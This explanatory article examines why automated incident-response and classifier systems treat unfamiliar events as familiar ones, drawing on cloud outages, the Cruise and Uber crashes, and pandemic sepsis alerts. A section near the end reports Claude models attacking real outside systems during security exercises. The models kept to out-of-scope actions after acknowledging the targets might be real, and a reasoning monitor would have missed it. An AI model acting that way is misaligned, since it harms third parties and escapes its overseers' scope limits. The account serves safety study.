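# Why AI response systems treat unfamiliar incidents as familiar ones, and when they should call a person

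## What happens when a response system meets an event it was never trained on?

A response system takes in signs of an incident, diagnoses the problem, and proposes or carries out a response. The incident might be an outage at a cloud provider, a medical emergency, a hazard on the road or an intrusion into a computer network. Older systems followed rules that engineers wrote by hand, while newer ones learn from records of the signs, causes and fixes of past incidents. This works well when a new incident resembles past ones, but when it doesn't, the system often responds as if it were the most similar past incident, without indicating that the match is uncertain.

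Much of the public evidence comes from cloud computing, because large providers publish accounts of their outages and some let researchers study their archives. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a public dataset, contains 950 incident reports from five large cloud systems. The root causes of these incidents, the underlying faults that produced their symptoms, include configuration errors, software bugs, exhausted resources and failures that cascade from one service to the next.

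### From alert to repair

A cloud incident usually passes through four stages, according to *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023). In detection, a monitor or a user raises an alert. Triage assigns the incident to a team, diagnosis looks for the root cause, and mitigation restores the service. An automated system handles these stages by matching the incoming signals to a known kind of incident, selecting a playbook, acting on it and checking the result. A playbook is a stored procedure for diagnosing or fixing a known kind of incident. At any point the system may instead pass the decision to a person, which engineers call escalation or a handover.

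*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks after applications on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. One of its detectors, a short piece of ordinary code, looks for any service that refers to a missing ConfigMap (a stored set of configuration values). When it finds one, it returns the matching playbook with the names of the service and the ConfigMap filled in. A language model then checks that the ConfigMap is missing. If it is, the model applies the repair and redeploys the application, and the session ends when every health check passes. If the ConfigMap is there, the model drops the playbook and investigates from scratch.

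Most of the risk is in the match, because the later steps depend on it. The final check tests whether the symptoms have gone, so it catches only some bad matches. Saha and Hoi (2022), in *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps*, mention a server whose memory use suddenly jumps. A restart clears the symptom, but the underlying bug remains until someone looks for it.

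### Classifiers, case retrieval and agents

Systems differ mainly in how they match incidents to causes. A classifier uses the signals to compute a probability for each cause on a fixed list, then picks the most probable one. A list with no option for "none of these" is called a closed set.

A retrieval system looks up similar past incidents instead of choosing from a list. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) used an archive of 98,308 past incidents from one company. A language model summarized each report, and an encoder converted the summary into 768 numbers, with similar reports getting similar numbers. For each new incident, the system retrieved up to 20 of the most similar cases, and GPT-4 used these cases and their known causes to write a cause for the new one. The retrieved cases raised GPT-4's scores by an average of 49.7% compared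 with giving it no examples. Twenty random cases raised them by only 5.9%, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing cases similar to the new incident. However, those scores mostly measure how closely the output matches the engineers' wording. When the people responsible for 28 of the incidents rated correctness from 1 to 5, GPT-4 averaged 2.47.

A language-model agent can investigate an unfamiliar incident by querying logs, running scripts and revising its hypothesis as results come back. The agent that Li and colleagues built works out what signs the application would show if a suspected cause were real, then checks for those signs. Such agents are already in commercial use. Microsoft reported in 2026 that it ran more than 1,300 of its Azure SRE Agents on its own services and that they had mitigated over 35,000 incidents. Customers choose whether the agent only recommends actions or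 also takes them. The Ops Agent from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, proposes a specific action with steps for undoing it and waits for approval.

In practice, systems combine these designs. Microsoft's agent keeps runbooks (another name for playbooks) and past incident resolutions in its memory, so it usually starts from what worked before, even though it could in principle reason from scratch.

### When the data change

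If *x* stands for the signals and *y* for the cause, then p(x) describes how often each pattern of signals occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability of a cause given the signals. A system learns both, directly or indirectly, from past incidents. Distribution shift is any difference between the data it learned from and the data it receives in use.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the probability of each diagnosis given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. Software logs regularly produce it. Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) note in *LLM4Log*, a review of 145 papers, that logs keep changing as teams update and reconfigure their software. If an update rewords the message for a full disk, the input changes, but the diagnosis should still be a full disk.

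Under label shift, the frequency of each cause, p(y), changes, but each cause still produces the same signals at the same rates, p(x|y). Chen and colleagues found one type of incident, caused by invalid customer settings, 11 times in 15 days. Suppose that stuck messages appear in 90% of incidents with a bad customer setting and in 30% of incidents with a network fault. If the two causes are equally common, the probability that stuck messages come from a bad setting is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. In a week with nine network faults for every bad setting, that probability drops to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%, so a network fault becomes the better guess for the same alert.

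With concept shift, the link between signals and cause changes, so p(y|x) changes even if p(x) does not. Suppose engineers move the service that authenticates mail onto a new network route. Messages pile up in the queue in the same way and as often as before, but the cause is now an unreachable authentication service instead of a bad customer setting. The archive that Chen and colleagues studied contains both causes, with nearly the same symptom.

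### Events with no right answer on the list

In each of those examples, the right answer was still among the answers the system could give. A novel event is an incident whose cause or structure is absent from the system's training data and stored cases, whatever its symptoms. A classifier with a closed set of causes must assign them probabilities that add up to 1, so if the true cause is not listed, all of that probability goes to wrong answers.

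Designers can give the system the option to say that an incident is new. When Chen and colleagues ask a language model which past incident has the same cause as the current one, they list "Unseen incident" as the first option. This only helps if the model chooses it.

Unfamiliar incidents are common. In a year of incidents from a Microsoft email service, 163 out of 653, or about 25%, had a new category of root cause. The one-year window may inflate that share, since a cause last seen two years earlier would count as new. But new causes keep appearing because the services keep changing. *Tenets of SRE* (Treynor Sloss, 2017), an account of how Google runs its services, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes to a live system.

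Some novel events produce strange inputs, such as an error code that has never appeared before or a sensor reading far outside its usual range. Such an input is out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and a system can in principle detect this from *x* alone. Other novel events produce inputs that look ordinary. In the Microsoft archive, the symptom of an attacker's exploit that was new to the engineers was processes crashing across a large group of servers, and a full disk also made many processes crash.

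An unfamiliar event that looks ordinary is more dangerous, and a better model alone can't fix that. If a new cause and an old one produce the same *x*, no calculation on *x* can tell them apart. The match looks good, so nothing prompts further checks, and the system runs a playbook for a fault that isn't there. This wastes time, and at worst the playbook adds a second fault or destroys the evidence of the first.

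People make this mistake too; psychologists call fixation on a familiar solution the Einstellung effect. Cloudflare is a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. When its network began to fail on November 18, 2025, staff at first suspected a huge denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a service. The cause was a change to database permissions, according to a statement by its chief executive, Matthew Prince, quoted in Willison (2025). The change doubled the size of a file read by the company's bot-detection software, which crashed because the file exceeded a built-in limit. Computer Weekly reported that two coincidences had made an attack look likely. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down, and early on the network seemed to recover for short periods. The company had also spent the preceding months fending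 off record attacks, according to a commentary in SC Media, and that history probably made staff quicker to suspect another.

Engineers at AWS had a different experience a month earlier, during an outage that lasted more than fourteen hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an internal system in a state that had no established recovery procedure. The engineers knew this and took care not to make matters worse.

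How ordinary an event looks also depends on how much evidence the system has collected. In one incident from the Microsoft archive, the alert showed only failed connections to a server, and the error log recorded an unknown host. Neither was enough to identify the cause. A count of network sockets showed that the machine had run out, with a single process holding 14,923 of the 15,276 in use. This is the best argument for agents that investigate, since they can add evidence to *x* until they can distinguish two causes that looked alike.

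### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability that a system assigns, or appears to assign, to its answer being right. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right.

A hypothetical closed-set system handles 100 incidents and reports 80% confidence on every one. Seventy-five are familiar and 25 are novel, about the proportion in the Microsoft data. The system is perfectly calibrated on the familiar incidents, so it gets 60 of them right. It gets none of the novel ones right, because the correct answer is not among its options. Its overall accuracy is 60%, 20 points below its confidence.

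An engineer could close that gap by making the system report 60% confidence every time. Because calibration is measured on averages, it would then be perfect over the 100 incidents, but the system would still be wrong about every novel event. A person reading its output would see the same 60% beside a sound diagnosis and a wrong one. Deciding when to call a person requires confidence that drops in the particular cases where the system is wrong, which is much harder to achieve than calibration.

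### Why reuse is normally right

Matching new incidents to old ones can still be sensible. Li and colleagues cite a Google figure that a good playbook cuts repair time by a factor of about three. The figure comes from Google's own account, in which Treynor Sloss compares engineers who have a playbook with engineers who are "winging it". It appears to summarize experience, since the account gives no data for it, and it concerns people, not software. Treynor Sloss adds that no playbook replaces smart engineers who can think on their feet.

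*TSG Suggester* (2026), a system for finding the right troubleshooting guide, is based on the observation that a large share of incidents are recurrences for which a correct procedure already exists. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) cites a study of 152 severe incidents in which engineers mitigated over 90% with such procedures. It also describes a production failure that misleadingly looked like a database closing its connections. An engineer knew from experience to go straight to the processor load on a different component, found it at 98%, and restarted that component.

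Li and colleagues tested an AI agent with and without stored playbooks on 30 incidents that repeated known faults with different details. The median time to resolution was 282 seconds with the playbooks and 584 seconds without them. The agent solved about as many incidents either way.

Having seen an incident before does not automatically make it faster to resolve. Saha and Hoi studied about 2,000 investigations at Salesforce and found that repeated incidents took about as long to resolve as new ones. They argue that this was largely because nobody had a good way to reuse the old findings. Knowing the category of cause does not settle what to do, either. *Diviner* (2026), which draws on several thousand incidents in recommendation and ranking systems, reports that median repair times vary more than tenfold across and within categories.

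Most incidents recur only in a loose sense. About three quarters of the Microsoft email incidents fell into a category of cause that engineers had seen before. But in the archive behind the GPT-4 study, only 18.8% of incidents had a highly similar predecessor, while 10.7% resembled no earlier incident and 70.5% fell in between. For that middle group, a system has to judge whether a partial resemblance is good enough.

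Even so, reusing playbooks makes the average repair much shorter. Suppose a repair takes 30 minutes from scratch and 10 with the right playbook, in line with Google's threefold figure, and that a quarter of incidents are novel. If the system always tries a playbook first, and the wrong one adds *c* minutes to a novel incident before the investigation starts over, the average is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (30 + c), or 15 + 0.25c minutes. This is less than 30 minutes as long as *c* is under an hour. A designer who looks only at average repair time will therefore choose a system that tries a familiar playbook first, and will usually be right to. A pointless restart takes well under an hour, but a playbook that deletes the wrong data or, in a hospital, a treatment for the wrong emergency does far more harm than an hour's delay.

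## What has gone wrong when deployed systems met unfamiliar events?

On the road, following the wrong response plan can injure someone within seconds. Investigators have reconstructed two such crashes from the cars' logs, and hospitals and an AI company have documented comparable failures. Only one of these four cases clearly fits the usual explanation, that the system met something new. In the others, the system either missed a suitable answer that was available or started from a false statement that people had given it.

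### A frontal collision recorded as a side impact

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, crossed an intersection in San Francisco alongside a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the driverless car's lane. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath.

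Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to examine the crash and released its report in a filing with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, since only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts. It also concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

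Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision based partly on the type of object and partly on its estimate of where the impact was (front, rear, left or right). The car would make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but after a less severe collision it would pull over to the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic. The software located the impact from the positions it had recorded for nearby objects just before contact. By then the woman was lying on the road, and the lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light) detected only one raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The software placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and had the car pull over. It should have recorded a frontal collision with a person who might be under the car.

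The software's error was about where she was. It had also intermittently stopped labeling her a pedestrian, but when choosing a response it treated everything other than a vehicle or large object as a person, so better recognition of pedestrians would not have changed what it did.

The car received more evidence after the decision, but its response did not change. A front wheel ran over the woman and set off the anti-lock brakes. One of the cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. Almost four seconds after contact, the traction control activated because her body was resisting the car's movement. The car finally stopped because a monitor for equipment faults detected that one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others. The software made another wrong diagnosis, this time a malfunction, but the immediate stop it ordered was the right action.

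Exponent also found that the map mislabeled the edge of the lane where the car first stopped. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of the error, the software kept looking for a place to pull over. If the label had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it was, even though the software had misclassified the collision.

Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's permit because, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the cars were unsafe and Cruise had not disclosed the second movement when it met with officials the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with regulators. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first impact. They tried to show regulators the full video but did not point out the dragging.

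Cruise then recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the updated version would have kept the car stationary. The company estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a week would have one every ten weeks to two years.

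Cruise removed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce, according to Koopman's (2024) safety analysis of the crash. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, closed its investigation with a note, *ODI Resume* (2025), which records that Cruise has gone out of business and that none of its driving software is in use on public roads.

### A pedestrian with a bicycle

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian.

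The second-by-second record in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, shows the label changing again and again:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
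| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software used each label to predict how the object would move. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Every time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, which were the best evidence that she was walking across the road.

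The software's list of labels included "pedestrian". It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it had kept that label on the person continuously. The NTSB attributes the software's failure to keep the label to a design that did not account for jaywalkers.

To read the situation correctly, the software only needed to detect that something was moving steadily toward the car's lane, whatever the object was. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away and traveling at about 45 mph. Within its limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake, it needed roughly 140 feet to stop. The car could have stopped in time if the software had started braking normally at any point until about two seconds before impact.

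An option for unknown cases is only as safe as the response designers attach to it. This software could label an object "other", so it was not limited to a closed set of known types. But it assumed that an object labeled "other" would stay still, and ignored the object unless it was directly in the car's path. Because of that assumption, the software made matters worse by using the label repeatedly.

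The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping in time would have required harder braking than its limits allowed. It then held off braking for a full second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless hard braking. It relied on the operator to step in, but the software did not alert her during that second. Afterward, since it could no longer avoid the crash, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the vehicle gradually. It was not designed to brake as hard as possible just to soften an impact.

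For most of the six seconds before the crash, the operator was looking down toward where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. So the official finding is mainly about supervision, and the software's errors matter because nobody was in a position to correct them.

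The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

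After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's label changes and brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on while its own system drove.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

In early 2020, many US hospitals were using a model from the medical-records software company Epic to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Then patients with COVID-19 began to arrive, many with fevers. In April, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

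*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes these alerts as spurious. According to the paper, the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would make this a case of concept shift. The model misclassified a new viral disease as the kind of illness it had been trained to recognize.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared sepsis alerts in two one-week periods, one three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the other three weeks after it. Alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

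Part of that rise was to be expected, because hospitals had canceled elective surgery and the patients who remained were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, canceled surgery would have raised the share of patients with alerts only from 9% to about 14%, because the original 953 alerts would have come from a smaller number of patients. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from patients whose condition had worsened.

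Those additional alerts may often have correctly identified patients in danger, since more than a quarter of the patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, but they point out that many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection. That response may not suit COVID-19 even when the alert is accurate. A better interpretation would have been "dangerously ill, possibly from a new virus", but a sepsis score cannot represent that.

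Even accurate alerts can become unmanageable. Karandeep Singh, who worked on both papers, noted in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that well-resourced hospitals also have a limited capacity to respond. That limit was a reason to turn the alerts off regardless of their accuracy, although doing so also removed any that were correct.

At Michigan, people, not the model, detected the problem, and a committee responsible for clinical AI had the authority to act on it. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that arrangement more widely. They say clinicians should have an easy way to report suspicious output, and a committee should monitor each model and be ready to suspend or retrain it. Their checklist covers new diseases and other "black swan" events, but it lists only general options, such as switching the model off for a while, because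 the right fix depends on the cause.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

The most recent case is a set of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic, which develops the models, described the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the real internet. They should have recognized that the exercise had gone wrong and that some of the systems within reach belonged to outsiders, and then stopped.

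Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the incidents mainly as operational failures in which models had believed what people told them. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation, after a closer analysis of three of the incidents convinced it that the models had leaned toward believing they were in a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were not.

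The strongest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model clearly identified its surroundings as real in only about 1% of steps, described the results as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in the rest. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model had to raise the issue itself.

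It was also reasonable for the model to discount the evidence somewhat, since a good simulation is meant to look real. Suppose the instructions deserved 99% confidence, so that the odds were 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation. Seven independent observations, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would multiply the odds of the real internet by 2⁷, or 128, making it more likely than a simulation. Observations from a single session are not independent, and a convincing simulation makes each of them less informative. But the session lasted more than 1,800 steps, and once online the model never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

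An internal research model did run such tests and concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. It stopped much later, after it recognized a real company's name. Claude Opus 4.7 targeted a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack.

A more accurate diagnosis would not have been enough to keep Mythos 5 within the exercise. At one decision point, researchers added evidence that the systems were real, then let the model continue. It acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but still took actions outside the exercise in about 45%, as often as before. It stopped pursuing those actions only when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it sometimes looked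 for a simulated route to the same goal.

The models also tended to continue with what they were already doing. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs if it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier. This resembles the Einstellung effect, except that the model persisted with a course of action as well as a diagnosis.

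The internal research model behaved very differently when researchers added an instruction allowing it to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When they restarted it from the point where its original target had shut down, it quit within four steps in every run.

Anthropic has since tightened its monitoring, secured its test environments and set new requirements for outside partners. It has also added tests with mixed signals about whether the setting is real. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how they would behave on real systems. One of the company's new monitors, which checks a model's written reasoning,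 would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model wrote a convincing case that the setting was simulated.

### How new were these events?

COVID-19 is the only clear example of a novel event, since no records of the disease existed when Epic built its model. But the evidence of a wrong diagnosis is weakest in this case, because nobody measured how many of the additional alerts were false.

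The San Francisco crash was a rare arrangement of familiar elements. The software had the correct category and response available but chose wrongly from a partial view. In Tempe, Uber's design did not account for people crossing roads away from crosswalks, which happens every day. In the security exercises, people gave the models a false premise, and the models then handled the contrary evidence badly. Correcting the premise would have prevented those failures, but the models would still have tended to mishandle contrary evidence.

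In the three non-medical cases, later evidence did not correct the system's first interpretation. Cruise's software did not revise its choice of response, Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions, and Mythos 5 took signs of the real internet to be features of an elaborate simulation. At Michigan, the correction came from nurses, who were not relying on the model's score to judge their patients.

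Ordinary engineering could have prevented or reduced much of the harm. The Volvo's built-in automatic braking would probably have prevented the Tempe crash, and Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. No one could have written a procedure for COVID-19 in advance, but a simple daily count would have shown alerts rising while the number of hospital patients fell.

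Some of these fixes look easier in hindsight than they were. Few engineers would have guessed that a mislabeled lane edge could contribute to dragging a pedestrian. Other fixes concerned risks that people already knew about. Uber had chosen to delay emergency braking and depend on an operator, and the exercises were supposed to run without internet access.

A cautious default is a more general safeguard because it can work even when nobody has foreseen the event. After hitting a person, for example, a car could stay still until someone has checked underneath it. But caution can also cause problems. Cruise designed the pull-over to get cars out of active traffic, and Uber delayed braking because braking hard for false alarms is also dangerous. If many cars stop at once, as Waymo's did during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, they can block the streets.

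## Why does a trained classifier stay confident about unfamiliar inputs?

Trained classifiers often don't become less confident as inputs become less like anything in their training data, and their confidence can even rise. A sepsis score, for example, has no output for a new virus, and unusual symptoms may not lower its confidence. There are four main reasons, and a remedy for one usually leaves the others in place.

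### Dividing 100% among the wrong answers

A closed-set classifier divides 100% probability among the causes on its list, so its confidence in one cause depends on how much better that cause explains the evidence than the others do. It can therefore be very confident even when none of them explains the evidence well.

Suppose a system knows three causes of outages. Before it looks at any signals, it gives them probabilities, or priors, of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then a very odd pattern of signals arrives. The likelihood of the pattern, meaning the probability that a given cause would produce it, is one in a million for a full disk and far lower for the other two. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides the result by the total:

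| Cause | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability given the signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disk | 0.6 | 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.5% |
| Expired certificate | 0.3 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.5% |
| Bad network route | 0.1 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.02% |

The system is 99.5% confident that the disk is full, although a full disk would almost never produce this pattern. The only sign of a problem is the total of the fourth column, about 6 × 10⁻⁷, which means that the pattern would occur about once in 1.7 million incidents if the list of causes were complete. The system loses this information when it divides by the total. If every likelihood were a thousand times smaller, it would still report the same 99.5%.

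If we add a fourth option, "something else", with a prior of 0.01 and a likelihood of 10⁻⁴, and multiply the other priors by 0.99 to make room, the probability of "something else" is about 63%, and that of the full disk drops to 37%.

But someone has to choose that last likelihood. An archive can show how often new causes have turned up, which helps with the prior, but it has no records of what an unknown cause looks like. If the likelihood is 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁴, the probability of "something else" falls below 2%. If it is 10⁻³, the probability rises to 94%. A designer also can't treat every improbable pattern as new, because any sufficiently detailed record is improbable. The exact sequence of log lines in a routine incident may never occur again.

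Most neural networks compute a score for each cause instead of a likelihood. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the gaps between scores. With two causes, confidence in the leading one is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)).

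Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, found that rejecting inputs with a low top probability helped somewhat but did not solve the problem of fooling images, which can get a confident label without showing anything recognizable. A threshold of 90% would also have missed the odd outage above. *Managing the unknown* (2023), a survey of research on recognizing unknown classes, notes that classifiers often assign inputs from unknown classes to a known class with high confidence.

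### Confidence that grows with distance

A classifier that is suitably unsure near its training data can still become certain far away from it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for a very common type of neural network in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

A ReLU network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. As long as the same units have positive sums, the network's final scores are a linear function of its input. The network therefore splits the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies one linear formula in each.

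Multiplying an input *x* by a growing number α moves it outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't come back to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the score for cause *k* is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. As α grows, the constants aₖ become negligible, and the gap between the leading cause's score and any other grows in proportion to α.

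If there are two possible causes and their scores differ by 0.5, the network's confidence in the higher-scoring one is 62%. Ten times farther out, the difference is about 5 and confidence is 99.3%. Confidence rises as the input moves farther from the training data, even though the evidence for that cause is no better.

The theorem holds in almost every direction. It requires that no two causes have exactly the same slopes in a region, a condition that an ordinary trained network seems unlikely to violate. Hein and colleagues also show that some classifiers don't have this problem. A radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from the training examples, gives every class about the same probability once the input is far from all of them.

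To measure the distance required, the researchers multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise until an ordinary network was 99.9% confident about them. The median multiplier was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

Many of those scaled inputs were no longer valid images, because pixel values have a maximum, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply when inputs are bounded. It is more relevant to some incident data than to photographs. A queue that usually holds 100 messages can grow to 100,000, and the classifier receives that number unless engineers cap or rescale it. The theorem also covers only networks with ReLU-type units, which excludes most large language models.

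The theorem's biggest limitation is that it applies only far from the training data. Many novel events produce inputs close to that data, like the exploit in the Microsoft archive that crashed processes much as a full disk does. An experiment by Hein and colleagues shows that lowering confidence on inputs far from the training data need not lower it on closer ones. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to spread its confidence evenly over noise images, including nearby variations chosen to make it as confident as possible. Its average confidence on noise dropped from 83% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten categories. But on photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other categories, average confidence was 76% before and after the training.

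A more principled fix for distant inputs is to replace the network's single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights and average the predictions. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) showed that doing this for the last layer alone stops confidence from approaching 100%, although it could still level off too high. Far from the training data, the gap between scores and the uncertainty about that gap both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio settles at a constant. A follow-up by the same researchers, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), made the uncertainty grow faster than the gap. Confidence then falls to an even split far from the data, while predictions near the data stay the same.

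### Rules that the training data can't settle

When unfamiliar inputs are closer to the training data, the network often goes wrong because it has learned a different rule from the one its designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on standard tests but fails under other conditions.

Their simplest demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned to tell them apart and did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put stars and moons in the other corners, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position instead of their appearance.

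Nothing in the training pictures could have shown that relying on position was wrong. Position, shape and even the number of white pixels all separated the two groups. Ordinary test pictures came from the same source, so they couldn't reveal which rule the network was using. The experiment measured accuracy, but it also suggests why a network can stay confident when its rule fails. Position always predicted the correct group during training, so high confidence was justified there, and the network saw no examples in which position and shape disagreed.

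The toy network was unusually easy to mislead because its design treated each position in the image separately. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, the usual kind for images at the time, could not have taken this shortcut, but real data contain subtler ones. They describe a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate. It performed much worse on scans from new hospitals. An incident classifier could go wrong in the same way if nearly all the full-disk alerts in its archive came from one monitoring tool.

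The rule a network learns sometimes depends partly on chance. Training usually starts with random weights and processes the examples in random order, and different random choices can produce networks that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many such networks and provides no way to choose between them.

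Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the copies performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the normal photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

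The effect was smaller for other changes, such as altered brightness, where the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A larger model with much more pretraining scored higher on pixelated photographs, at 55.5%, but its copies' scores still varied several times more than on normal photographs.

Confidence can also vary by chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then compared the calibration of two copies on images from five types of camera. The two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four types in the training data, but markedly different calibration on the fifth, which was not in the training data. A hospital that tested both copies only on the four familiar types would not have found this difference.

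### Calibration that doesn't carry over

Developers usually check calibration on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The standard measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. To compute it, developers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

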